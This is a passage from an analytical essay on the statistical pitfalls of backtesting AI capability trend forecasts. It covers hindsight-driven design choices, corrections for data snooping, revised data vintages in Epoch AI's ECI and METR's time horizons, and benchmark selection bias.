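The same problem now arises with a possible second acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

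dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's models and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also matched the points well. A jump and a change of slope are hard to tell apart early on. If the pace doubles from 14 to 28 ECI points a year, the score after six months is 7 points above the old trend. A single 7-point jump with no change of pace gives the same result. After two years, the first forecast is 28 points above the old trend and the second is still 7 above it.

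## Choices made with hindsight that flatter a backtest

A tester can keep the latest scores out of the fit and still use them to design the backtest. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) describes the same problem with investment strategies. An experienced researcher knows how markets moved during the hold-out period and may use that knowledge in the design, consciously or not. A hold-out also doesn't account for how many designs the researcher tried before choosing one.

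Hindsight can flatter a backtest even if each researcher tries only one design. Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, point out that researchers in a field may collectively have tried many designs, and that this influences what each researcher then chooses.

### Series, scale, dates and definitions

The first choice is which series to test. In Epoch AI's study of four capability measures, a single straight line forecast best on WeirdML but not on the other three. A tester who reports only one measure can therefore support either the conclusion that a straight line forecasts best or the conclusion that it doesn't.

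The scale used for fitting also affects the forecast. Fitting an exponential to METR time horizons in minutes gave a forecast more than twice as high as fitting it on a log scale. A tester who has seen the outcome can tell which scale will make the backtest look better.

Moving the start date can make a bad curve look more accurate. In Epoch AI's data of December 2025, GPT-3.5 scored 118.6 on the ECI. Starting the series at GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4 cuts the error of the quadratic fitted on 31 March 2025 from 20.0 points to 8.4.

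The definition of the frontier can change whether a forecast is too low or too high. Five of the 13 reasoning-model records belong to OpenAI's "Pro" versions, which use more computing power per answer. A line fitted to the reasoning records in August 2025 is 1.5 points too low for 23 April 2026, the day GPT-5.5 Pro came out. If the tester leaves the Pro versions out of both the fit and the test, the line is 2.0 points too high.

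The tester also chooses where to split the data. In the first two ECI tests, that choice made the difference between an error of almost 19 points and one of less than half a point.

The break date and the curve bring the number of choices to seven. With only two options for each, a tester has 2⁷ = 128 possible backtests.

### How good the best of several poor curves looks

Suppose a tester tries k curves that all forecast equally badly. Their errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the hold-out has four points. The chance that a given curve's mean squared error exceeds xσ² is e^(−2x)(1 + 2x). The best curve's error exceeds that level only if every curve's does, so its median result solves

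[e^(−2x)(1 + 2x)]ᵏ = 1/2

The table gives the best curve's median root mean squared error as a fraction of σ, with a twelve-point hold-out for comparison.

| Curves tried | Four hold-out points | Twelve hold-out points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

When the curve with the lowest hold-out error is chosen from eight, it typically looks twice as accurate as it is. Even with twelve hold-out points, its error appears about 30% too small.

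Real curves share much of their error because they forecast the same outcomes, so the best one stands out less than this. But it can still beat a benchmark by chance. If the benchmark and all k curves are equally good and their errors are equally correlated, each has the same chance of coming first, so at least one curve beats the benchmark with probability k/(k + 1). For eight curves that is 89%, however long the hold-out is.

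### The reasoning split before reasoning models existed

Separate lines for reasoning and other models forecast the ECI well from 2025 origins. But nobody could have specified this split before September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Epoch AI's first ECI origin was in June 2024, so a backtest from that date needs a rule for cases with no reasoning models, or too few to fit a line.

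The next table compares two forecasting rules. Both use a single line through all records until a reasoning model appears, then continue from the first reasoning record at the slope of the non-reasoning line. They differ in December 2024, when there were two reasoning records. The first rule uses a line through those two, while the second keeps the non-reasoning slope until there is a third. The forecasts are for 306 days ahead, and a positive miss means the forecast was too low.

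| Origin | Reasoning records | Miss, line from two records | Miss, line from three records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 June 2024 | 0 | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| 12 September 2024 | 1 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 17 December 2024 | 2 | −11.6 | 3.1 |
| 31 March 2025 | 3 | −2.4 | −2.4 |
| 16 April 2025 | 4 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| 10 June 2025 | 5 | −1.8 | −1.8 |
| 7 August 2025 | 6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 7 October 2025 | 7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Average size of miss | | 5.7 | 4.6 |

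From the five 2025 origins, the split misses by 1.7 points on average, compared with 3.1 for drift and 3.5 for the single line. Over all eight origins, it still beats the single line's 6.5 points but does not beat drift's 4.4 under either rule. A tester could also choose the rule with hindsight, and that choice changes the December 2024 miss by almost 15 points.

A good defence of the split is that labelling o1-mini a reasoning model required no knowledge of later scores. Once OpenAI had released it, anyone could see that it worked differently from earlier AI models. An economist could similarly use a change in tax law as a variable once the law had passed. A forecaster in March 2025 could have fitted a separate line to the three reasoning-model records, and the forecast would have been only 2.4 points too high.

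However, the forecaster also had to guess that this change was the one that mattered. Developers change many things about their AI models, and most changes do not require a new trend line. The 2025 results are therefore best read as a test of a conditional forecast, which assumes that the forecaster has picked the right change and that no other change follows. They do not measure how well the method handles the arrival of a new kind of AI model, which caused the largest errors in the series.

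The same problem could return. Claude Fable 5.2 scored about six points above the reasoning line in November 2026. If later records stay that far above it, a tester in 2028 could start a third line at November 2026 and get excellent backtest results from 2027 origins.

The label is also partly a shortcut. Epoch AI counts every model up to GPT-4.5 as non-reasoning, apart from seven that it names, and every later model as reasoning. The reasoning group therefore includes the July 2025 version of Kimi K2, which answers without reasoning at length and scored three points more than GPT-4.5. Moving it to the non-reasoning records would raise their slope only from 6.4 to 7.0 points a year, so the difference in pace does not depend on this shortcut.

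### Break dates that move

A tester can avoid choosing a label by fitting the break to the scores. The December 2025 analysis in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* used 17 record scores from a dataset that starts in December 2021. Epoch AI fitted two lines that met at each of 5,000 candidate dates and chose the date with the smallest squared error. This was 8 April 2024, when the pace rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year.

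BIC supported a break in the trend. Even after the penalty for two extra coefficients, the broken line had a lower BIC than a straight one, at 47.0 against 50.4, and it had the lower BIC in about 80% of 2,000 resampled datasets. But the date of the break was very uncertain, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. That interval excludes 12 September 2024, where Epoch AI's later analysis splits the series.

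The two dates differ partly because the two curves have different shapes. Two lines that must meet can't reproduce a jump in scores, so the second line has to start before the jump to reach the scores after it. The reasoning line, extended backwards, meets the line through the five earlier ECI records in January 2024, eight months before o1-mini came out.

Analyses of METR's series also differ on when the trend broke. Epoch AI found a break in October 2024, with growth 40% faster afterwards. In a separate test posted on a forum, an analyst refitted the series a few thousand times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the record-setting AI models. A line with a break still fitted clearly better than a straight one. The median break date was in late April 2024, and half of the dates fell between late February and early May, but one in twenty fell around the start of 2023 or earlier.

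The forum result is good evidence that the break does not depend on a few particular AI models. But every refit could use scores from after the break, so the test cannot show that a forecaster would have found it in 2024.

Moving the break date by a few months can greatly change the forecast error. From the same five 2025 origins, a line fitted to all the ECI records since 8 April 2024 misses by 5.6 points on average, which is more than three times the error of the line fitted to the reasoning records and worse than using no break at all. The April line is too high every time because it counts the jump to o1-mini as part of the normal pace.

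### Correcting for the search

Econometricians have developed tests that allow for a search over methods. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, tests whether the best of many methods beats a benchmark by more than luck would explain. With forecast errors from a rolling-origin test, it works as follows:

1. At each origin, subtract each method's loss from the benchmark's loss.
2. Average these differences for each method, and call the largest average V.
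3. Draw a new set of origins at random, in runs of neighbours, and use the same draw for every method.
4. Subtract each method's original average from its average in the new draw, which removes any real advantage, and keep the largest result.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at least 500 times. The p-value is the share of results that exceed V.

White tested 3,654 equations for forecasting the next day's return on the S&P 500, each using three of 29 market indicators. Over 758 days, the best equation had a p-value of 0.107 when treated as the only one tried. Accounting for all 3,654 equations raised the p-value to 0.367.

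The ECI tests are small enough to work through as an example. The expanding line is the benchmark, and the methods tried are drift, the sliding line and the naive forecast. Drift does best, beating the benchmark by an average of 2.1 points. If each draw consists of two runs of four origins, wrapping round at the end, there are 64 equally likely draws. When only drift is considered, four of the 64 draws exceed its 2.1-point advantage, which gives a p-value of 0.06. When all three methods are considered, six draws do, and the p-value rises to 0.09.

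Both extra cases come from the naive forecast, even though it is by far the worst method. Adding very poor methods can therefore make White's test too strict. Both p-values are also far too low for eight overlapping origins. The corrected Diebold–Mariano test gave a p-value of 0.44 for drift against the line.

White's test requires a stationary series and the losses of every method tried, including the abandoned ones. Researchers can continue one another's searches without revealing their methods, but they have to use the same random draws and pass on the largest results so far. For AI trends, nobody has a record of every curve tried and dropped.

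A search over split dates needs a different correction. Hansen and Timmermann studied a test of whether adding predictors to an equation improves its forecasts. If a researcher tries every split between 10% and 90% of the sample and reports the best, a test at the 5% level gives a false positive 15% of the time with one added predictor and almost 22% of the time with five. False positives are most common when the hold-out is short, and trying only the splits between 80% and 90% raises the rate above 10%. Real improvements are easier to detect with an early split, which leaves a long hold-out.

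One remedy for choosing the split with hindsight is to calculate a p-value at every allowed split, take the smallest, and compare it with a stricter threshold. With one added predictor, the smallest p-value must be below 1.3% to count as significant at the 5% level.

*Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size* (Rossi and Inoue, 2012) does something similar for the amount of data in each fit. Studies of monthly exchange rates, for example, had used windows of 93 to 216 months. Rossi and Inoue calculate the test statistic for every window from 15% to 85% of the sample, then compare either the largest or the average with critical values that account for the search. The method can also detect a real difference that a single arbitrary window would have missed.

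For the 18 records on the joint ECI frontier, those limits would allow windows of 3 to 15 records. The critical values of both tests come from large-sample theory, which is unreliable with so few points. Rossi and Inoue's test also assumes that, if the methods are equally good, the series has no structural breaks, which is doubtful for the ECI.

Bailey and colleagues ask how often the method that wins on one half of the data does worse than the median on the other half. They call this the probability of backtest overfitting, and estimate it in four steps:

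1. Make a table with one row per period and one column for every method tried.
2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks.
3. For every way of choosing half the blocks, find the best method on those blocks and its rank on the others.
4. Count how often that rank is below the median.

The eight ECI origins make four blocks of two, which can be split in six ways into one half for choosing a method and another for testing it. The four methods compared are the expanding line, the sliding line, drift and the naive forecast. Drift wins the first half in four splits and then comes first or second in the other half. The expanding line and the sliding line each win once and then come third. The winner therefore ranks in the bottom two in two of the six splits, so the estimated probability of overfitting is 33%. Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting a strategy when this probability exceeds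 5%.

Six splits are far too few for a reliable estimate. Bailey and colleagues recommend using well over ten methods and 16 blocks, which can be split into halves in 12,870 ways. Neighbouring ECI forecasts also overlap, so one unexpected result can favour the same method in both halves and make the estimate too low. Adding very poor methods also lowers the estimate, because the winner then easily stays above the median.

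*The Validation Crisis* (Saks, 2026), a self-published book, applies corrections from finance to forecasts of advanced AI. Saks had registered a prediction that the corrections would widen one well-known forecast's interval by a factor of at least 2.3, but they widened it by a factor of 1.285.

### Registering forecasts in advance

Only publishing a forecast before the outcome is known fully protects it from hindsight. For an AI trend, the forecaster should register the series, the definition of the frontier, the curve and its scale, the data used for the fit, the dates to be forecast, the benchmark, and the error measure. The forecaster should also state how the forecast will be treated if developers introduce a new kind of AI model, to avoid later arguing that it no longer applies.

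Leaving even one of these choices open can make the result hard to score. METR's forecast with a four-month doubling time proved more accurate than its seven-month one, but the four-month forecast was not METR's main one. A reader who scores only the four-month forecast is choosing with hindsight, even though METR published both in advance.

Epoch AI chose its six-month forecast horizon in advance, which is useful even as a partial commitment. But people who had seen the data came up with the study's eight curves, including the reasoning split.

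Registration also does not help if many people register forecasts and readers remember only the best one. The best of twenty equally poor registered forecasts will look as good as the best of twenty curves in a backtest, so somebody has to keep the full list and score every forecast on it.

Epoch AI came close to registering an ECI forecast in September 2026, when it published expected scores for new records up to 1 January 2027. Its central forecast for that date is 170, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176. But according to its *Our latest work*, Epoch AI announced a new statistical method for calculating the index on 4 November, so a tester now also has to choose which version of the ECI to score the forecast against.

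## Testing with the data as they stood at the time

Epoch AI keeps revising old ECI scores, so the version used matters for backtests as well as for registered forecasts. The ECI tests above fitted every line to a table from September 2026, even for origins in 2024, when those numbers were not yet available.

### How economists handle revised data

Economists call the version of a dataset that existed on a given date its vintage. Governments first estimate output growth from incomplete information, then revise the estimate as tax records and census data arrive. Every few years they also change the definitions. In *A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to the Data Bank*, Croushore and Stark (2000) follow the US growth figure for the first quarter of 1977. The first report, in May 1977, put it at 5.2% a year. Revisions raised it to 7.5% that August, 8.9% two years later and 9.6% in late 1980, then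 lowered it to 5.6% by February 1986 and 5.0% by 2000. An economist running a backtest in 1981 from an origin in May 1977 would therefore have used 9.6%, while a forecaster in May 1977 had 5.2%.

To avoid this, Croushore and Stark built a dataset for the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia that shows what an analyst could have known in the middle of each quarter since November 1965. Interns typed much of it from old printed reports. When the team could not tell whether a figure was public by a given date, it left the figure out.

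Revised data can make a forecasting method look much better than it was. *A real-time data set for macroeconomists* (Croushore and Stark, 2001) cites a 1991 study in which Diebold and Rudebusch tested the index of leading indicators, which is meant to signal where the economy is heading. The index predicted industrial production far worse with the data available at the time than with revised data. Later researchers found that forecasts using the original index were no better than those using past industrial production alone. Some other studies found only modest effects, so the size of the effect depends on the series and the method.

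Revisions tend to affect long averages less than single quarters, but they can still change them. US business investment grew by 5.7% a year in the early 1990s according to the 1995 vintage of the data, and by 2.7% according to the 1999 vintage. Much of the difference came from a new method of adding up quantities.

### Why an old ECI score contains new information

Solving the ECI formula for an AI model's capability C gives

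C = D + ln[p / (1 − p)] / s

where p is the model's score on a benchmark, D the benchmark's difficulty and s its steepness.

Suppose an AI model scored 25% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 145 and a steepness of 0.21. This result alone implies a capability of 139.8. If results from later AI models lower the estimated difficulty to 142, the implied capability falls to 136.8, although the model's score is still 25%. In the real index, each AI model has at least four scores, which limits such changes. Epoch AI warns in its *FAQ* that values may shift slightly even for models whose data have not changed.

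Some shifts have been large. The next table compares Epoch AI's scores from autumn 2025 and September 2026. Where the older table lists several settings for one AI model, the comparison uses the highest.

| AI model | Autumn 2025 | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 125.7 | 126.2 | +0.5 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 128.4 | 128.8 | +0.4 |
| o1 | 140.8 | 142.7 | +1.8 |
| o3 | 144.3 | 147.1 | +2.8 |
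| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 146.2 | 145.8 | −0.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 134.9 | 140.6 | +5.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 142.5 | 146.9 | +4.4 |

Re-estimation explains only part of this. Aigazine reports that Epoch AI stopped scoring each setting separately and now uses each AI model's best results across settings. This new scoring method cannot directly explain the change for Kimi K2, because that model had only one setting in the older table.

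The revisions also changed the frontier. The June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scores higher than every earlier AI model in the older table, but lower than o3 in the newer one, so it no longer sets a record. Fitting a line to each table's frontier as of 7 August 2025, using only the reasoning models that appear in both tables, gives a forecast for 9 June 2026 of 160.8 from the older scores and 163.0 from the newer ones. The record that day was 162.5, so the two forecasts differed from each other by more than either differed from the actual record.

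The scale itself also depends on later information, because GPT-5 is one of its two reference models:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (C of GPT-5 − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

where C is capability before rescaling. If new results widened the gap between those two models by 10% and left the others where they were, Claude Fable 5's score would fall from 162.5 to 159.5. Nobody could have used this scale in June 2024, because GPT-5 did not exist.

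A clean backtest would refit the index at each origin. For a June 2024 origin, the tester would remove all later AI models, benchmarks and results, reapply the rule for which AI models have enough scores, and re-estimate every C, D and s. Epoch AI publishes its code, so this is feasible.

The tester would also need two other AI models to fix the scale. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be a poor choice, because they are less than four points apart and GPT-4's 90% interval is over nine points wide. Llama 2-7B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are about 32 points apart, so errors in their scores would distort the scale less. Once the outcome is known, the tester can use the same two models to convert it to the forecast's scale.

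Removing later results is hard because a table may list a score under the model's release date instead of the date of the test. The autumn 2025 table lists GPT-4's score on a mock maths contest for 2024–2025 under 14 March 2023, the day GPT-4 came out. A tester who filtered the table by date would give a forecaster in March 2023 a score on questions that had not yet been written.

Epoch AI does not mention refitting the index at each origin in its comparison of eight curves. Its finding that a single line rose too slowly would probably hold after a refit, because the jump to reasoning models was much larger than the revisions to earlier scores. The ranking of the faster curves is more likely to change.

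### METR's two revisions

In January 2026, METR released version 1.1 of its time horizons. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. It also moved to different testing software, which had a relatively small effect. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 AI models, partly because some were no longer available. These are the doubling times before and after:

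| AI models released | Original version | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The trend since 2019 still uses the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and its doubling time did not change. The trend since 2023 became steeper because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. It now has time horizons growing 6.9-fold a year, up from 4.6-fold. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two versions measure slightly different things.

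The revision also changes how accurate a past forecast looks. The forecast of 142 minutes for GPT-5, based on a four-month doubling time, was very close to METR's original estimate of 138. Version 1.1 raises the forecast to 153 because the forecast's starting point is slightly higher, but it raises the estimate to 214. The forecast is now too low by a factor of 1.4.

The second revision, on 3 March 2026, corrected a mistake in how METR fitted each AI model's success curve. Until then, METR had chosen the curve that maximised

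10 × (weighted log-likelihood) − β²

where β is the steepness of the curve. The β² term penalised steep curves, so the fitted ones were too shallow. Suppose a strong AI model succeeds at 80% of two-hour tasks. If its log odds of success fall by 0.55 each time the task length doubles, its 50% time horizon is 11.5 hours. With a shallower fall of 0.50, it is 13.7 hours. For a weak AI model that succeeds at 20% of half-hour tasks, the same change lowers the time horizon from 5.2 minutes to 4.4. The mistake therefore tended to make the trend too steep. Correcting it cut recent estimates by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less.

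Further revisions would probably also affect the newest AI models most. METR found that leaving out the publicly available tasks would cut Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon from about 12 hours to 7. A rough correction for errors in the human task times would cut it by 25–40%. Most of the reasonable alternatives METR tried lower recent time horizons, so a forecaster should allow for the latest estimates being revised down.

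A revision by METR can also change the ECI, because Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists METR time horizons among the index's inputs.

### What seven systems can show

Costa's audit tested whether public measurements are good enough to support forecasts, using data up to 12 August 2026. It covers 62 AI systems chosen for the purpose, 27 closed and 35 open-weight (free to download).

To compare METR's two versions, Costa fitted a line to the logarithms of the old and new time horizons of seven systems. A slope of 1 would mean the new version multiplied every time horizon by the same factor, which would leave doubling times unchanged. The estimated slope was 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. One doubling on the old scale therefore equals about 1.2 doublings on the new one, and a doubling time of 165 days becomes 137 days, close to the 131 that METR found.

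The interval just excludes 1, which is some evidence that the scale stretched, but the amount is very uncertain. A forecast of five doublings on the old scale could correspond to anywhere from 5.1 to 7.0 doublings on the new one, and the time horizons at the two ends of that range differ by a factor of 3.6. Costa calculates that a tester would need about 31 systems to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% change in slope.

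The result may also depend on one family of AI models. METR's January post gives old and new estimates for seven models, and a line through them has a slope of 1.26. Without the two versions of GPT-4, the slope is 1.03. Costa's slope stayed between 1.126 and 1.275 when any one system was left out, but this check never removes two related models at once. The most cautious conclusion is that version 1.1 lowered GPT-4 relative to later models. It is unclear whether it also stretched the scale among recent ones.

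Compute and capability data overlap just as little. Only seven systems in Costa's sample have both a training compute estimate and a METR time horizon. No open-weight system has a time horizon, and 19 of the 27 closed systems lack a compute estimate, including all those from 2026. Seven points can show that compute and time horizons rose together, as almost any two growing series would, but they cannot separate the effect of compute from everything else that changed over the same years. The sample also has no 2026 data to hold out for testing forecasts of time horizons from compute.

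Nearly three-quarters of the quantitative results in the audit come from METR. METR's results share tasks and methods, so a single revision by METR can change most of the evidence at once.

### Benchmarks that stay in the data

A dataset depends on which benchmarks were selected for it, as well as on revisions to their scores. Epoch AI looks for widely used, unsaturated benchmarks, on which scores have not yet bunched up near the top. Its comparison of curves also needed benchmarks that cover many releases. These requirements are sensible, but they favour benchmarks on which AI models improved visibly over a long period. Developers have little reason to keep reporting scores that stay near zero, and a benchmark whose scores reach the ceiling within months produces too short a series.

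Suppose annual gains on a large group of new benchmarks are normally distributed, with an average of 10 percentage points and a standard deviation of 5. If people keep running only the half with the largest gains, the survivors will have gained 14 points on average. A backtest on those survivors includes benchmarks partly because their scores later rose. Farmer and Lafond's technology sample had a similar bias, since it left out technologies without a significant trend.

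Benchmark selection affects the ECI differently because the index has a fixed scale. It rises by exactly 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, whichever benchmarks it includes. Choosing faster-moving benchmarks can still change how fast progress looks before Claude 3.5 Sonnet and after GPT-5, and so whether progress seems to have sped up.

### A procedure

A tester can avoid most of these problems by preparing before the outcomes are known:

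1. Save a dated copy of the data, code and definitions whenever any of them changes. A list of changes is useful but can't replace the old files. Epoch AI's *Changelog* for its compute database records that it clarified its criterion for frontier models in May 2025, for example, but a tester also needs the list of models as it stood before.
2. Record when each score became public as well as when the AI model came out. If the date is uncertain, leave the score out of early origins, as Croushore and Stark did.
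3. Choose the benchmarks from those that existed at the origin, and follow all of them to the end of the test. If developers stop reporting one, keep its last record as a minimum or run the benchmark on newer AI models.
4. At each origin, refit any index first, then rebuild the frontier from the new scores, and only then fit the trend.
5. Compare each forecast with both the first published outcome and the latest revised one, after converting them to the scale of the forecast.
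6. Run the same backtest on today's data and report both sets of errors, so that readers can see how much of the apparent accuracy comes from revisions.

Saved copies often do not exist for older origins. Epoch AI launched the ECI after all eight of the origins tested above, so a tester can only reconstruct what it would have shown. The tester can use the scores' dates to remove later results, but any later corrections to the older scores will remain.
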